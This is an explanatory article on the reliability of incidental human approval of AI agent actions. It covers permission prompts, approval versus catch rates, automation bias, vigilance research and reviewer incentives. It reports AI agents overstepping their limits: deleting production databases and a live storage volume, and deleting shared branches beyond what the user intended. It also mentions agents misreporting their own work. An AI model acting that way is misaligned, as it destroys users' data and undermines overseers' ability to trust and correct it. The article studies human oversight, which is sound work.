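# Reliability of incidental human approval of AI-suggested actions

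## What incidental approval is and how it arises

An AI agent is an AI system that acts through tools, for example by running commands, editing files or sending messages. Because agents make mistakes that can be harmful or impossible to undo, their makers usually put a person between a proposed action and its execution. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) observe in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that policymakers, developers and the companies that deploy agents all treat human oversight as a priority. In many cases, though, nobody chose the person who oversees the agent. It is whoever sits at the keyboard, owns the account the agent is using, or still has to press "send".

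For example, a developer might ask Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, to fix a failing test. The agent concludes that the database no longer matches the project's files and proposes to run `prisma migrate reset --force`, a command from Prisma, a toolkit that connects programs to databases. In Prisma 7, this command deletes the database and all its data, then creates an empty one with the same name and rebuilds the tables. The agent has no database account of its own. The command takes its connection details from the project's configuration file, so it runs with whatever access the developer has stored there. Its text is the same whether the file points to a scratch copy on a laptop or to live customer records.

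In Claude Code's Manual mode, a prompt now appears. According to Anthropic's documentation, it shows the command with a short description, and the developer can usually choose to proceed, to proceed and not be asked again about similar commands, or to refuse. If the developer chooses the first option, Prisma detects that an agent is running the command and blocks it. The error message instructs the agent to explain what it was about to do. The agent must also warn that the data cannot be recovered, establish whether the database is a development or a production (live) one, and obtain explicit consent. It asks the same developer, and if they agree again, it sets a variable that records the consent and reruns the command.

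The example is invented, but Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* (March 2026) lists attempted migrations against a production database among incidents in the company's internal log.

This developer is an **incidental approver**, someone whose consent an AI action needs only because of their access rights, their presence or a leftover manual step. Nobody appointed or trained them to check the action, or gave them time to do so. A **designed approval workflow**, by contrast, is a check that someone set up on purpose, with a named reviewer, criteria, the relevant information, time, authority to refuse and some measure of performance. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) describes human oversight in similar terms, as structured human decisions at defined points, matched to the risk, reversibility and sensitivity of the action. *From Language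 Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) treats an "approval widget" on the screen as insufficient and calls for evaluators to record what reviewers detect, how well they intervene, how long they take and how well the system recovers.

### Three routes into the role

An agent usually runs in somebody's terminal with that person's access to files, tokens and accounts, so that person becomes the approver. They may not know how far their access extends. eWeek's *Claude Wiped a Database in 9 Seconds After ‘Guessing Instead Of Verifying’* reports that PocketOS, a software company, had a token for routine work on its hosting service and did not realise that the token also gave access to production. An agent used it to delete a live storage volume, and no human had to confirm the deletion first. If a prompt had appeared, the person reading it would have had the same mistaken belief about what the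 token could do.

Access also determines who can finish a piece of work. A **pull request** is a proposed change to shared code that someone with the right permission must merge. When an agent writes the change, a person with that permission has to merge it, whether or not they know that part of the code.

Incidental approval can arise when a person has to carry out a step by hand, such as pasting an AI-written query into a database console, sending an email that a model drafted, or running a script. The step exists because nobody has yet connected the AI to the console or the mail server, but it gives the person a chance to see the text. Organisations sometimes rely on people noticing problems during everyday work like this. Anthropic's February 2026 risk report lists reports from staff who see surprising behaviour while using its models for ordinary work as one of its monitoring safeguards,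 separate from the human review of code before it enters shared codebases.

Many organisations already required a second engineer's approval, a doctor's signature or a supervisor's initials before they used AI agents, and these requirements still apply when an agent does the work. Some platforms have adjusted them. GitHub's *Review output from Copilot* explains that, in repositories that require approvals, a developer who asks Copilot, GitHub's AI coding agent, for a pull request cannot provide a required approval for it, and another reviewer must approve it. This stops developers from requesting a change and approving it alone, but it also leaves the deciding approval to a colleague who did not ask for the work and may not know why it was done.

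### The checkpoint and the person at it

People who talk about a "human in the loop" tend not to distinguish between whether somebody designed the checkpoint and whether somebody chose and equipped the person at it.

A **permission prompt** is a checkpoint that asks the user to allow or deny one action before the agent takes it. Engineers think carefully about when it appears, but the reviewer is usually incidental. *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (2026) describes a common arrangement in which the software blocks actions that a deny rule forbids, lets through those that an allow rule covers, and sends the rest to the human. These are **standing rules**, decisions made in advance to allow, ask about or block a whole class of actions. In Claude Code, a deny rule overrides an ask rule, which overrides an allow rule. The rules determine which actions reach a person,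 but who that person is, what they know and how much time they have depend on who started the session.

Deciding which actions should require approval remains difficult. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) treats this as an unsolved problem, because too many prompts lead people to approve mechanically, while with too few, a prompt may come only after an irreversible step. Michael and Roesner (2026), in *How Agents Ask for Permission*, surveyed 21 proposed permission systems, compared them with five commercial agents and found sizable gaps in usability, transparency and user control.

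Mitchell and colleagues point out that the same user must pursue their own goal through the agent while also judging whether each step is safe and foreseeing its consequences. In the database example, the developer wants a passing test, and refusing the command delays it.

When users answer a prompt, they say whether the agent may do something, not whether they meant it to. Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, conclude from interviews and a survey of software practitioners that permission systems should treat permission and intent separately. **Overreach** is an agent action that goes beyond what the user asked for, and it can occur even when the agent has permission to act. In one example from Anthropic's account, a user asked an agent to "clean up old branches", meaning old lines of work in a code repository. The agent found branches on the shared server that matched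 a pattern and issued a command to delete them, although the user may have had only local copies in mind. To spot overreach at a prompt, users have to read the command and compare it with what they originally intended.

An incidental approver can also be well qualified to review the AI's action, as when the person who pastes its query into the console happens to be the company's database specialist. But the review tends to be less reliable when she is away and someone else runs the query.

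### Hard cases

A *code owner* on GitHub is a person or team responsible for particular files. According to GitHub's *About code owners*, the platform automatically requests their review when a pull request changes those files, and administrators can require their approval before merging. Code owners are therefore not incidental approvers in the strict sense, because somebody designed the checkpoint and named the reviewer. However, the qualification GitHub itself enforces is write permission for the repository. One code owner may have written the module, and another may be listed through team membership. If neither has criteria for AI-written changes or time set aside to read them, and no one counts the problems they miss, the organisation has appointed a reviewer without setting up the rest of the review workflow.

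A doctor who must sign an AI-drafted letter is harder to classify. The signature is a deliberate checkpoint and the doctor is an expert, but the requirement developed for letters that doctors wrote or dictated themselves, when signing meant vouching for their own work. To check a draft they didn't write, doctors need the source material and time to compare the draft with it. A doctor who has both is working in something close to a designed workflow, but even a very good doctor with forty drafts to sign at the end of a clinic is an incidental approver of the AI's text.

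A manager copied on a ticket that records an agent's planned change is not an approver if the change goes ahead regardless. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* similarly treats asking only after an irreversible action as notification, which gives no control. If the ticket states that work will start on Friday unless someone objects, the manager can refuse, but her silence counts as consent. A ticket she never opened then looks the same in the records as one she read and accepted.

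### What an approval rate leaves open

The **approval rate** is the share of proposed actions that the reviewer allows, and companies can easily measure it. The **catch rate** is the share of bad proposed actions that the reviewer stops. A **false refusal** blocks an action that was harmless and wanted.

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of prompts. Suppose a reviewer approves the same share of 1,000 prompts, 5 of which are for dangerous commands. The 30 refusals may include all of the dangerous commands or none.

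| Reviewer | Dangerous actions stopped (of 5) | False refusals (of 995) | Approval rate | Catch rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recognises every dangerous command | 5 | 25 | 97% | 100% |
| Refuses only harmless commands | 0 | 30 | 97% | 0% |
| Refuses 30 prompts at random | 0.15 on average | 29.85 on average | 97% | 3% on average |

The random reviewer would let all five dangerous commands through about 86% of the time.

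The general relation makes the reason plain. Write *d* for the share of actions that are dangerous, *c* for the catch rate and *f* for the share of harmless actions refused. Then

approval rate = 1 − [*d* × *c* + (1 − *d*) × *f*].

If *d* is 0.5%, going from catching no dangerous requests to catching all of them changes the approval rate by only half a percentage point, while a rise in *f* from 1% to 4% changes it by almost three. When dangerous requests are rare, the approval rate therefore mostly reflects how people treat harmless ones.

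The number of refusals limits how many dangerous actions a person can have stopped. If 60 of the 1,000 commands were dangerous and the person refused 30, they stopped at most half of the dangerous ones. To find the actual share, someone has to know which commands were dangerous, either by planting them or by examining the record afterwards.

A reviewer can also approve almost every action and still catch most overreach. In Anthropic's auto mode, a second AI model called a classifier reviews actions in place of the user. Anthropic reported in March 2026 that the classifier let through 99.6% of 10,000 ordinary actions from the company's own staff and stopped 83% of 52 real cases of overreach. The overreach sample is small, and Anthropic drew it separately from the ordinary traffic, but the results show that a high approval rate doesn't necessarily mean the reviewer failed to check.

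False refusals also matter. They waste time, and when a check often fires on harmless actions, people come to expect that the next action will be harmless too. Prisma notes that its consent check fires whichever database the agent is about to reset, even a throwaway one. Approving the reset is nearly always right for a developer who mostly works on throwaway databases.

Researchers have separate names for the ways in which a reviewer comes to give that answer without looking, and the database example can illustrate each:

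- **Automation bias** is following an automated recommendation in place of one's own search for and weighing of evidence, as when the developer accepts the agent's word that this is the test database and never opens the configuration file.
- **Automation complacency** is checking an automated system less than its error rate warrants, typically because it has been reliable, as when the developer used to open the file every time and has given up after months without a surprise.
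- **Habituation** is a weakening response to a signal that keeps being repeated, so that the prompt itself barely registers.
- **Approval fatigue** is the decline in attention to approval requests as they accumulate, for instance over a long afternoon of them.

### How the check disappears

An incidental check lasts only as long as the inconvenience that created it. When a team connects the agent directly to the mail server, the person who used to press "send" is no longer involved. The team thinks it has only saved someone a chore, because it never listed that step as a safeguard.

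Alexey Grigorev, who runs an online course platform, described a loss of this kind in *How I Dropped Our Production Database and Now Pay 10% More*. In February 2026 he let Claude Code run Terraform, a tool that creates and destroys cloud infrastructure, instead of going through its plans by hand, and the agent destroyed the live system. He wrote afterwards that delegating those commands "removed the last safety layer". He again reviews each plan and runs each destructive command himself, now as a deliberate safeguard.

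Permissions widen in a similar way. If a user answers a Claude Code prompt for a shell command with "Yes, and don't ask again", the program saves a rule that applies to every future session in that repository, even if the user only wanted to get rid of an interruption.

Administrators can remove a checkpoint for a whole project. GitHub ordinarily waits for a human's approval before running automated workflows on Copilot's changes, since those workflows may have access to tokens and secrets. In *Optionally skip approval for Copilot coding agent Actions workflows* (2026), GitHub announced a setting that removes this step for teams that want faster feedback and accept the risk. Six months later, in *Copilot code review can now approve pull requests* (2026), it introduced an option, off by default, that counts Copilot's own approval toward the number a repository requires. A repository that requires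 one approval can then meet that requirement without a human reviewer, even though the wording of the rule hasn't changed.

Some companies have deliberately removed the approval step. Anthropic made auto mode the default for interactive Claude Code sessions in the terminal and the VS Code editor, so the per-action prompt in the database example now appears mainly to users who have chosen Manual mode. Anthropic tested the classifier against human approvers before making the change. Prisma instead removed the reset command in version 8, so developers no longer have a reset to approve.

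## Why a person able to refuse may not check

Engineers who automate a process tend to leave people the steps they did not know how to automate. *Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) describes how operators in process plants and on flight decks can be left with "an arbitrary collection of tasks", and designers may have given little thought to supporting them. Monitoring was at least part of these operators' jobs, so they were more like appointed reviewers than the developer in the database example is. The difficulties Bainbridge found therefore apply to designed approval too, and an incidental approver has less help with them.

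### Attention and repetition

Bainbridge cites vigilance research showing that even a highly motivated person cannot keep effective visual attention on a display where very little happens for more than about half an hour. She infers that people cannot watch for unlikely faults and that an automatic alarm has to do it. If she is right, a developer who watches an agent's output scroll past should catch fewer bad actions after half an hour than at the start, however much they care about the result.

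Like an alarm, a permission prompt interrupts people who are doing something else. This avoids the half-hour limit, but people can become habituated to the prompt because it looks much the same for a harmless command as for a ruinous one. Bainbridge noticed a similar problem with logbooks, a classic way of making operators pay attention. People can write down numbers "without noticing what they are", and pressing "yes" requires even less attention. If people are becoming habituated, they should spend less time on each prompt as the prompts accumulate, even when the commands get no simpler, and should slow down again when the prompt looks different. Mitchell and colleagues suggest that organisations track review times for this reason. But people also read faster with practice, so a falling review time indicates weaker checking only if the catch rate falls too.

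In *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), Parasuraman and Manzey reviewed the experiments on automation complacency and automation bias. They found that complacency occurs when people have several tasks at once and their manual tasks compete with the automated one for attention. It affects both experts and novices, and simple practice does not overcome it. Automation bias leads to errors of omission, where people miss a problem because the system did not flag it, and errors of commission, where they follow a wrong recommendation. It affects teams as well as individuals, and training and instructions do not prevent it. They concluded that the two phenomena overlap and that attention is central to both.

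An incidental approver is nearly always at the keyboard to do other work. The review therefore implies that they will catch fewer bad actions when that work is demanding, and that reducing the work will help more than reminding them to read carefully. The review's evidence comes from older automated systems and decision aids. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) cautions that researchers have rarely tested whether findings about reviewing suggestions apply to agents that act.

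### Rare errors and earned trust

Human inspectors miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare. *Flow-by-Flow* (2026), an analysis of human review in fields where errors have serious consequences, points out that a more accurate AI can therefore take more work to verify, because its remaining errors are harder to find. If the same is true when people review agents' commands, a person reading the same kinds of command should catch a smaller share of the bad ones when they make up 1 in 500 than when they make up 1 in 10. An experiment that plants many bad commands would then overstate how well people catch them at work.

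When bad actions are rare, people can also easily come to trust an agent too much. If 2 actions in 1,000 are bad, a person who stops reading them has an 82% chance of approving the next 100 without approving a bad one. Each uneventful approval seems to support the decision to stop. But someone who approves without reading learns of a mistake only if they notice the damage, and a deleted database table may go unnoticed for weeks.

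Real evidence of reliability takes much longer to collect. *Counting the Bandages* (Lijo, 2026) applies a standard statistical rule: to show with 95% confidence that an error rate is below p, a reviewer must carefully check about 3/p actions and find no errors. For a rate of 1 in 500, that means about 1,500 checks on the same kind of task. Few people who stop checking will have done nearly that many. Where trust grows out of uneventful approvals, people should also check more after a failure they can see and then gradually check less, even if the agent has not improved.

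### What the reviewer cannot see or no longer knows

Some reviewers pay attention but have no means of judging what they review. Bainbridge argued that when a computer works faster than a person and weighs more factors, nobody can verify in real time that it is following its rules correctly. The operator can only judge whether its decisions seem acceptable. She wrote that the person monitoring the computer has "an impossible task" if the plant installed it because human judgement was inadequate.

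The facts a reviewer needs to judge an agent's action may be in its plan, its earlier commands, the configuration it read or another agent's output. Mitchell and colleagues describe this material as dense, quickly generated and scattered across components that can change or disappear. They cite research in which experienced developers took shortcuts, treating an agent's plan as a "faithful proxy" for what it would do and assuming code was correct if it passed its tests. Agents can also give misleading accounts of their own work. More time at the approval prompt should therefore help mainly when the reviewer has evidence that does not come from the agent, such as the address of the database the command will reach. Extra explanation from the agent may make reviewers more confident without helping them catch more errors.

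People also lose the knowledge they would need to check an action. Bainbridge observed that how efficiently people recall knowledge depends on how often they use it, and that operators develop this kind of knowledge only by using it and seeing the results. She worried that automated plants were relying on the skills of former manual operators, which later generations could not be expected to have. Even a skilled operator needs to know the current state of the process, and manual operators might arrive 15 to 30 minutes before taking over to learn it. A developer who returns from another window to answer a prompt may spend only a few seconds on it.

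There is some evidence of a similar effect with AI. Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026), in *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*, cite randomised experiments by Shen and Tamkin in which developers learned a new programming library. Using AI impaired their conceptual understanding, code reading and debugging, which people need to review code. Because these developers were still acquiring the skills, the experiments are weaker evidence about whether experienced developers lose skills they already have. Aouad, Lykouris and Zhong (2026), in *Human-AI Productivity Paradoxes*, use a formal model to show that more AI assistance can lower productivity when skill depends on how people work. For approvals, this predicts that people who have delegated a task for longer will catch fewer errors in it than equally senior colleagues who still do it by hand.

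Mitchell and colleagues sum up their position as "oversight degrades the overseer". They add that training could worsen the problem. If developers train an agent on users' approvals, and tired users approve whatever reads smoothly, the training rewards confident summaries and plans that are easy to skim, which make careless approval more likely. They call this a potential loop and do not measure it in a deployed agent.

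They also answer the objection that people will adapt to agents as they adapted to search engines. They reply that a search engine returns results for the user to evaluate, while an agent asks the user to authorise actions and keep track of a plan already running. This difference is a good reason to expect slower adaptation, but it does not show that people will fail to adapt. Much of their evidence on declining ability comes from users' own reports and from tasks such as essay writing. This evidence makes the decline plausible but does not show how much the decline lowers the catch rate at a prompt.

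### When checking pays

A rested, skilled and well-informed person may still decide that a check is not worth the trouble. Suppose the reviewer cares only about their own costs and benefits. They inspect an action when

*p* × *d* × *s* × *L* > *c*,

where *p* is the chance that the action is bad, *d* the chance that inspection reveals it, *L* the loss if it goes ahead, *s* the share of that loss the reviewer bears, and *c* the cost of inspecting. The left side is the loss that the reviewer can expect to save themselves by looking.

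In one example, *p* = 0.002, *d* = 0.6, *L* = $20,000 and *c* = $1.50, the cost of a minute's work at $90 an hour. An employee might bear 5% of the loss (*s* = 0.05) through a ruined weekend and some damage to their reputation. Inspection is then worth 0.002 × 0.6 × 0.05 × $20,000 = $1.20 to them, which is less than it costs, so they are better off skipping it. The employer bears the whole loss (*s* = 1), so the same inspection is worth $24 to the employer, sixteen times its cost.

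The table shows what happens as the AI improves and nothing else changes.

| Chance that an action is bad (*p*) | Value of inspecting to the reviewer | Value to the employer | Does the reviewer inspect? | Bad actions that get through, per 100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | $6.00 | $120.00 | Yes | 400 |
| 0.003 | $1.80 | $36.00 | Yes | 120 |
| 0.002 | $1.20 | $24.00 | No | 200 |
| 0.001 | $0.60 | $12.00 | No | 100 |
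| 0.0001 | $0.06 | $1.20 | No | 10 |

The reviewer stops inspecting when *p* falls below 1 in 400, but the employer wants inspections until it falls below 1 in 8,000, so their interests conflict between those two rates. If the AI improves from 3 bad actions in 1,000 to 2, more harm gets through because the reviewer stops inspecting. At the old rate, the reviewer caught 60% of the bad actions, so only 1.2 in 1,000 got through. The AI's rate therefore has to fall to 1.2 in 1,000 before the employer is as well off as it was with inspections.

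The jump comes from treating inspection as a yes-or-no choice. In Lijo's model, reviewers decide how long to look, and each extra minute is less likely to reveal an error. If they know the AI's true error rate, they spend less time checking a better AI, and errors get through at the same rate as before. The rate starts to fall only when the AI is so good that checking is no longer worthwhile at all. A prompt that people either glance at or investigate is closer to the yes-or-no version, and a long document is closer to Lijo's. In both, less checking cancels some of the benefit of a better AI.

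To save effort, people can also accept advice they know is worse than their own judgement. *When Thinking Pays Off* (Holstein, Hemmer and colleagues, 2025) shows that a rational person accepts an AI's answer unless the expected benefit of their own greater accuracy outweighs the effort of working the problem out. If a right answer is worth $10 more than a wrong one and the person would pay up to $1 to avoid working it out, they will accept an AI that is up to ten percentage points less accurate than they are.

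A second reviewer can give the first less reason to check. *Moral Hazard in Multi-Agent Language Models* (2026) describes a result by the economist Bengt Holmström about teams whose members share the outcome but cannot see each other's effort. Someone who receives only part of the return may put in less effort than would be best for the group. In the example, a lone reviewer facing *p* = 0.003 inspects because inspecting is worth $1.80. If they expect a colleague to catch 60% of the bad actions anyway, the value of their own inspection drops to $0.72 and they skip it. If the colleague reasons the same way, neither inspects and no bad actions are stopped, whereas two independent inspections would stop 84% of them. Adding a second required approval is therefore likely to reduce the time each reviewer spends, and the organisation may gain little.

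### What a designed workflow can change

An organisation has most influence over *c* and *d*. It can display the target database beside the command, give the job to someone who knows the system, and count review as part of their work. If a better display cuts the cost of inspection from $1.50 to $0.75, the employee in the example starts to check, though their stake is unchanged. But a display can show only what the organisation knows, and PocketOS did not know how much its token could access.

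Raising *s* is harder. An employer can hold people accountable for what they approve, as some experiments described later test, but few employees could repay a $20,000 loss. Blame also encourages people to refuse harmless actions, a drawback the formula omits.

Paying for good results becomes very expensive as the AI improves. *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox* (Yin, Su and Li, 2026) studies hired workers who correct an AI's output, a designed form of review. It proves that if pay rises in proportion to accuracy, the amount needed to keep workers trying grows at least as fast as 1/*p*. More elaborate schemes that reward only accuracy also require pay that grows without limit as *p* approaches zero. In the example, inspection raises the chance of a good outcome by only 0.12 percentage points, so a payment for each good outcome would have to reach $1,250 per action to justify a $1.50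 inspection. Nearly all of that money would reward outcomes that would have been good without the inspection.

Yin and colleagues propose planting errors at a known rate and paying reviewers a bonus for each one they catch. If 2% of actions are planted errors, the bonus is $150 and inspection finds 60% of them, a reviewer who inspects can expect $1.80 per action, however reliable the AI is. Mitchell and colleagues also recommend planting errors, to notice when somebody needs a break or retraining. Bainbridge had warned against artificially raising a computer's failure rate, because operators would stop trusting it. Her warning applies less if reviewers know that the organisation plants errors, but the planted errors must still look like real mistakes and be unable to do harm if someone approves them.

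The organisation can change the *p* that a reviewer faces, without changing the agent's own error rate, by choosing which actions to send them. Suppose all the bad actions in the example fall within the 2% of commands that touch production. One in ten of those commands is then bad, and inspecting one is worth $60 to the same employee who had no reason to inspect the whole stream. This works only if the organisation knows where the agent is likely to fail. Research by Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon, summarised in Wharton AI & Analytics Initiative's *When Better AI Makes Oversight Harder*, similarly favours AI that is predictably strong at some tasks and predictably weak at others over AI that is uniformly reliable.

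The loss *L* depends mostly on arrangements outside the review, such as backups and narrower access. A backup that cuts the loss to $2,000 also cuts the value of inspection to the employee from $1.20 to $0.12. If the backup works, the employer may be happy to accept this weaker incentive to inspect in return for the smaller loss.

Even a person with good incentives may not have time to check every action. At a minute each, one person can inspect 480 actions in an eight-hour day if they do nothing else. *Flow-by-Flow* gives the example of a review agency where AI triples the number of applications and better screening halves the error rate, so harmful approvals rise by half.

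### Why an incidental approver may do better

An appointed reviewer may not have a large stake or much knowledge. A developer who built the database may recognise its address immediately, and would have to spend the night restoring it if it were lost. If their *s* is 0.2 and their *d* is 0.8, inspection is worth $6.40 to them, and they will check. The same inspection is worth only $0.80 to a reviewer in a central team with an *s* of 0.05 and a *d* of 0.4, who will not check. The developer may also need less time to inspect the action, since they already know what the task was.

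Bainbridge argued that automation gives the operator a task that only someone in on-line control can do, meaning someone who is running the process and so knows its current state. An incidental approver who still does much of the work by hand has this knowledge, but a designated reviewer who sees only a queue of requests does not.

The advantage shrinks as the agent takes over more of the work. Mitchell and colleagues report that experts rely too heavily on AI as well, especially slightly outside their expertise, as when an experienced developer uses an agent to write in an unfamiliar language. The formula also leaves out the delay a refusal causes them. Mitchell and colleagues would give oversight to someone who does not benefit from approval. That removes a motive to approve, but it may also remove the person who knows the system best and would suffer most from its failure. An organisation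 could keep both by having the developer explain the change to an independent reviewer, though this would take more time.

### Where the calculation fails

The formula describes a person who treats each prompt as a decision. Someone who has habituated presses "yes" before asking what the command might do, so higher stakes or an easier inspection make no difference at that moment. Researchers can distinguish the two explanations by offering a bonus for catching bad actions. If people are weighing the effort of checking against the risk, the bonus should improve the catch rate even when the screen stays the same. If they are acting out of habit, it should do little until something breaks the routine, such as a prompt that asks them to type the name of the database. A person may also sensibly decide to skip routine checks at first and later skip an important one out of habit.

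People who do calculate have to guess *p*, and a long period without trouble encourages them to guess too low. The owner of a company bears the full $20,000 and should inspect at *p* = 0.002. But an owner who believes that the agent goes wrong once in 10,000 actions values an inspection at only $1.20 and skips it. Alexey Grigorev had nearly everything to lose when he let an agent run the commands that destroyed his own platform, so a large stake is not enough to make a person check.

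Lijo estimates the time lost to such a misjudgement when finding an error takes five minutes on average and missing one wastes ten hours. Reviewers who think the AI is ten times more reliable than it is save about 12 minutes of work per task but lose 33.5 minutes overall, once someone has dealt with the extra errors. Those who underestimate it by the same factor lose only about 7 minutes, so a reviewer in doubt loses less time by checking too much than by checking too little.

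The formula can also underestimate people. Bainbridge knew of an automated plant where managers had to be present during the night shift because the operators would otherwise switch the process to manual. They did more work than the job required, which she connected with how much skill matters to the people who have it.

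## Laboratory experiments on trust in automated advice

In a laboratory, the experimenter decides which signals or recommendations are wrong, and so can calculate exactly what share of the errors participants catch. But the experimenter also tells participants to watch a display or judge a case, and usually gives them easy access to the evidence they need. In that respect, they are more like appointed reviewers than incidental approvers. Experiments where checking competes with another task come closest to incidental approval.

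### Looking for something rare

During the Second World War, British radar observers flew over the Bay of Biscay looking for German submarines. They were well trained and motivated, but missed more blips on their screens the longer they watched. The Royal Air Force asked the psychologist Norman Mackworth to study the problem. In his Clock Test, published in 1948, people watched a pointer move in regular steps for two hours and reported the occasional double step. According to *Vigilance and Target Detection*, a review of research on monitoring, detection accuracy fell by about 10% in the first half hour and then declined more slowly.

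*The vigilance decrement* (2025), which looks back on 75 years of this research, reports that a telephone call during the session, a half-hour break or feedback on performance could reduce or remove the decline. Urging people to be especially attentive had no effect. Researchers still disagree about the cause. People may become worse at telling a double step from a single one, become less willing to report a double step, or stop looking for a while.

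A permission prompt interrupts people, as Mackworth's telephone call did, so the decline may matter less for prompts. But the same research also found that people detect a smaller share of signals when events come faster, even if the proportion of events that are signals stays the same. If that holds for prompts, a developer who answers sixty an hour will catch a smaller share of the bad ones than a developer who answers six, even when the same proportion of prompts are bad.

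The **low-prevalence effect** is the tendency to miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare. Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues demonstrated it in 2005 in a visual search task. According to *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect*, people in their study missed 7% of targets when 50% of displays contained one, and 30% when only 1% did.

Signal detection theory separates two possible reasons. *Sensitivity*, written *d′*, measures how well a person can tell targets from everything else. The *criterion*, here written *k*, is how much evidence the person wants before saying that a target is present. In the simplest version of the theory,

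miss rate = Φ(*k* − *d′*/2) and false-alarm rate = Φ(−*k* − *d′*/2),

where Φ(*x*) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below *x*. With *d′* = 3 and *k* = 0, a person misses 6.7% of targets and raises a false alarm on 6.7% of the other displays. If *k* rises to 1 and *d′* stays the same, misses rise to 31% and false alarms fall to 0.6%. The increase in misses is about what Wolfe's team found, even though this imaginary person sees just as well as before.

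Raising the criterion can also be sensible. Suppose 10 of 1,000 commands are bad. At *k* = 0, the person approves 0.7 bad commands on average and refuses 66 harmless ones. At *k* = 1, they approve 3.1 bad commands and refuse 6 harmless ones. The higher criterion is better unless approving a bad command is more than about 25 times as bad as refusing a harmless one. It probably is for a live database, but a developer who is inconvenienced by every refusal and bears only part of the harm from an accident may still prefer the higher criterion.

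Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026), in *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*, pooled 62 comparisons from 29 publications. When targets were rare, people's criterion for reporting one rose by 1.80 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 1.46 to 2.14), while their sensitivity did not reliably change. Radiologists and airport security officers did not differ reliably from novices. Smaller studies tended to report larger effects, which may reflect publication bias, so the true average could be lower.

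The shift was also larger when experimenters told people after every display whether they had been right. Without such feedback, some experiments on road hazards and cancer cells found no reliable shift. Developers seldom learn immediately whether an approval was a mistake, so the average shift in the laboratory may be too high for them. But most of the rare-target conditions in the analysis had targets in 2% to 5% of displays, and bad agent actions may be much rarer. *The ultra-rare-item effect* (2014) reports that detection fell with the logarithm of target frequency and was extremely low for the rarest items. It is unclear whether the lack of feedback or the rarity of bad actions would change the shift more.

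People may also miss rare targets because their minds wander. Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026), in *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, analysed 60 people who each searched about 1,400 displays for a letter T among Ls. After a quarter of the displays, the experimenters asked whether the person had been thinking about something else. In most of their analyses, mind wandering accounted for most of the low-prevalence effect. The rarer targets appeared in 10% of displays, so the result may not hold for targets that appear in only 1%.

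People whose minds had wandered also took longer to decide that no target was there. Organisations that track review times look for suspiciously fast approvals, but a slow approval may come from a reviewer whose mind had wandered.

### Monitoring alongside other work

In *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'* (Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh, 1993), 40 people used a simple flight simulator for four half-hour sessions. They steered and managed fuel by hand while an automatic routine looked for malfunctions, and they had to notice when the routine missed one. For some participants, the routine caught a constant share of malfunctions, either low or high, while for others the share switched between low and high every ten minutes.

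When people had other tasks to do, those using automation with constant reliability noticed substantially fewer of its failures after about 20 minutes than those using automation with variable reliability. When monitoring was their only task, people noticed failures very efficiently, whether reliability was constant or variable. People therefore became inattentive only when they had other work and the automation's reliability did not change.

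Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (1999), in *Does automation bias decision-making?*, compared people who had a computer aid with people who did not. Skitka's report to NASA, *Automation*, gives the details. While using a joystick to keep a moving circle on target, eighty students had to press the right button when a gauge entered its red zone or their aircraft passed a marker on a map. For half of them, an aid announced these events and recommended what to do. Over 100 events, the aid failed to announce six and gave a false instruction on six others. The experimenters told this group that the aid could be wrong and that the gauges and the map were always right.

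Students with the aid missed 41% of the events it failed to announce, while students without an aid missed 3% of them. When the aid gave a false instruction, students followed it 65% of the time, even though the correct reading was on the same screen.

| Type of event | Number of events | Average handled correctly with the aid | Average handled correctly without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aid was right | 88 | 83.0 | 71.9 |
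| Aid was silent | 6 | 3.6 | 5.8 |
| Aid gave a false instruction | 6 | 2.1 | 6.0 |
| All events | 100 | 88.7 | 83.7 |

The group without an aid never received the false instructions, and its overall score includes those six events as correct. According to the abstract, people without automation outperformed those who had it, which is true of the events where the aid failed. Over all 100 events, the people with the aid did better, gaining about eleven correct responses on ordinary events and losing about six on the aid's failures. The aid was therefore worth having unless a mistake on one of its failures was more than about 1.8 times as harmful as a mistake on an ordinary event. In a student simulation all mistakes are equally harmful, but the harm from an agent's failures can far outweigh the benefit of the chores it saves.

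The students underestimated the aid. They guessed that it announced 81% of events, when it announced 94%, and that 82% of its instructions were right, when about 94% were. So people can underrate a system and still follow it when it is wrong. Students who said afterwards that the aid had let them off-load responsibility made more errors of both kinds.

Professional pilots did something similar in a more realistic simulator. Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000) describes simulated flights from Los Angeles to San Francisco in which the warning system gave a false warning of an engine fire. The experimenters had reminded the pilots that five other indicators would show a real fire, but virtually all the pilots shut down an engine. In a questionnaire afterwards, they said that the message alone was not enough to diagnose a fire and that, without other signs,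 it would be safer to leave the engine running. The pilots knew the right policy but didn't follow it, which is a reason to be careful with surveys that ask people how they check an agent's work.

Skitka also tested whether a second person helps, in an experiment with 144 students in which half of the crews had one member and half had two. The second member was also responsible for monitoring, but had multiplication problems to solve as well. Across all crews, people missed an average of 1.85 of the six unannounced events and followed 3.25 of the six false instructions, and pairs did no better than people working alone. That fits the argument that a second reviewer gives the first less reason to check, although the experiment did not measure each person's effort. The second member was also busy with other work, as colleagues who approve pull requests usually are.

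### Experts with newer AI

*Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, summarises a 2023 mammography experiment by Dratsch and colleagues. Twenty-seven radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated 80% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 20% when it was wrong. The share fell from 81% to 25% among moderately experienced radiologists and from 82% to 46% among the most experienced.

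Experience helped, but the most experienced group still got more than half of those cases wrong. The experimenters made up the suggestions, so the results show how radiologists responded to advice labelled as AI but are weak evidence about any actual product. An AI that is wrong on 30% of cases would also be a poor one, and radiologists who used it for longer might have learned to distrust it.

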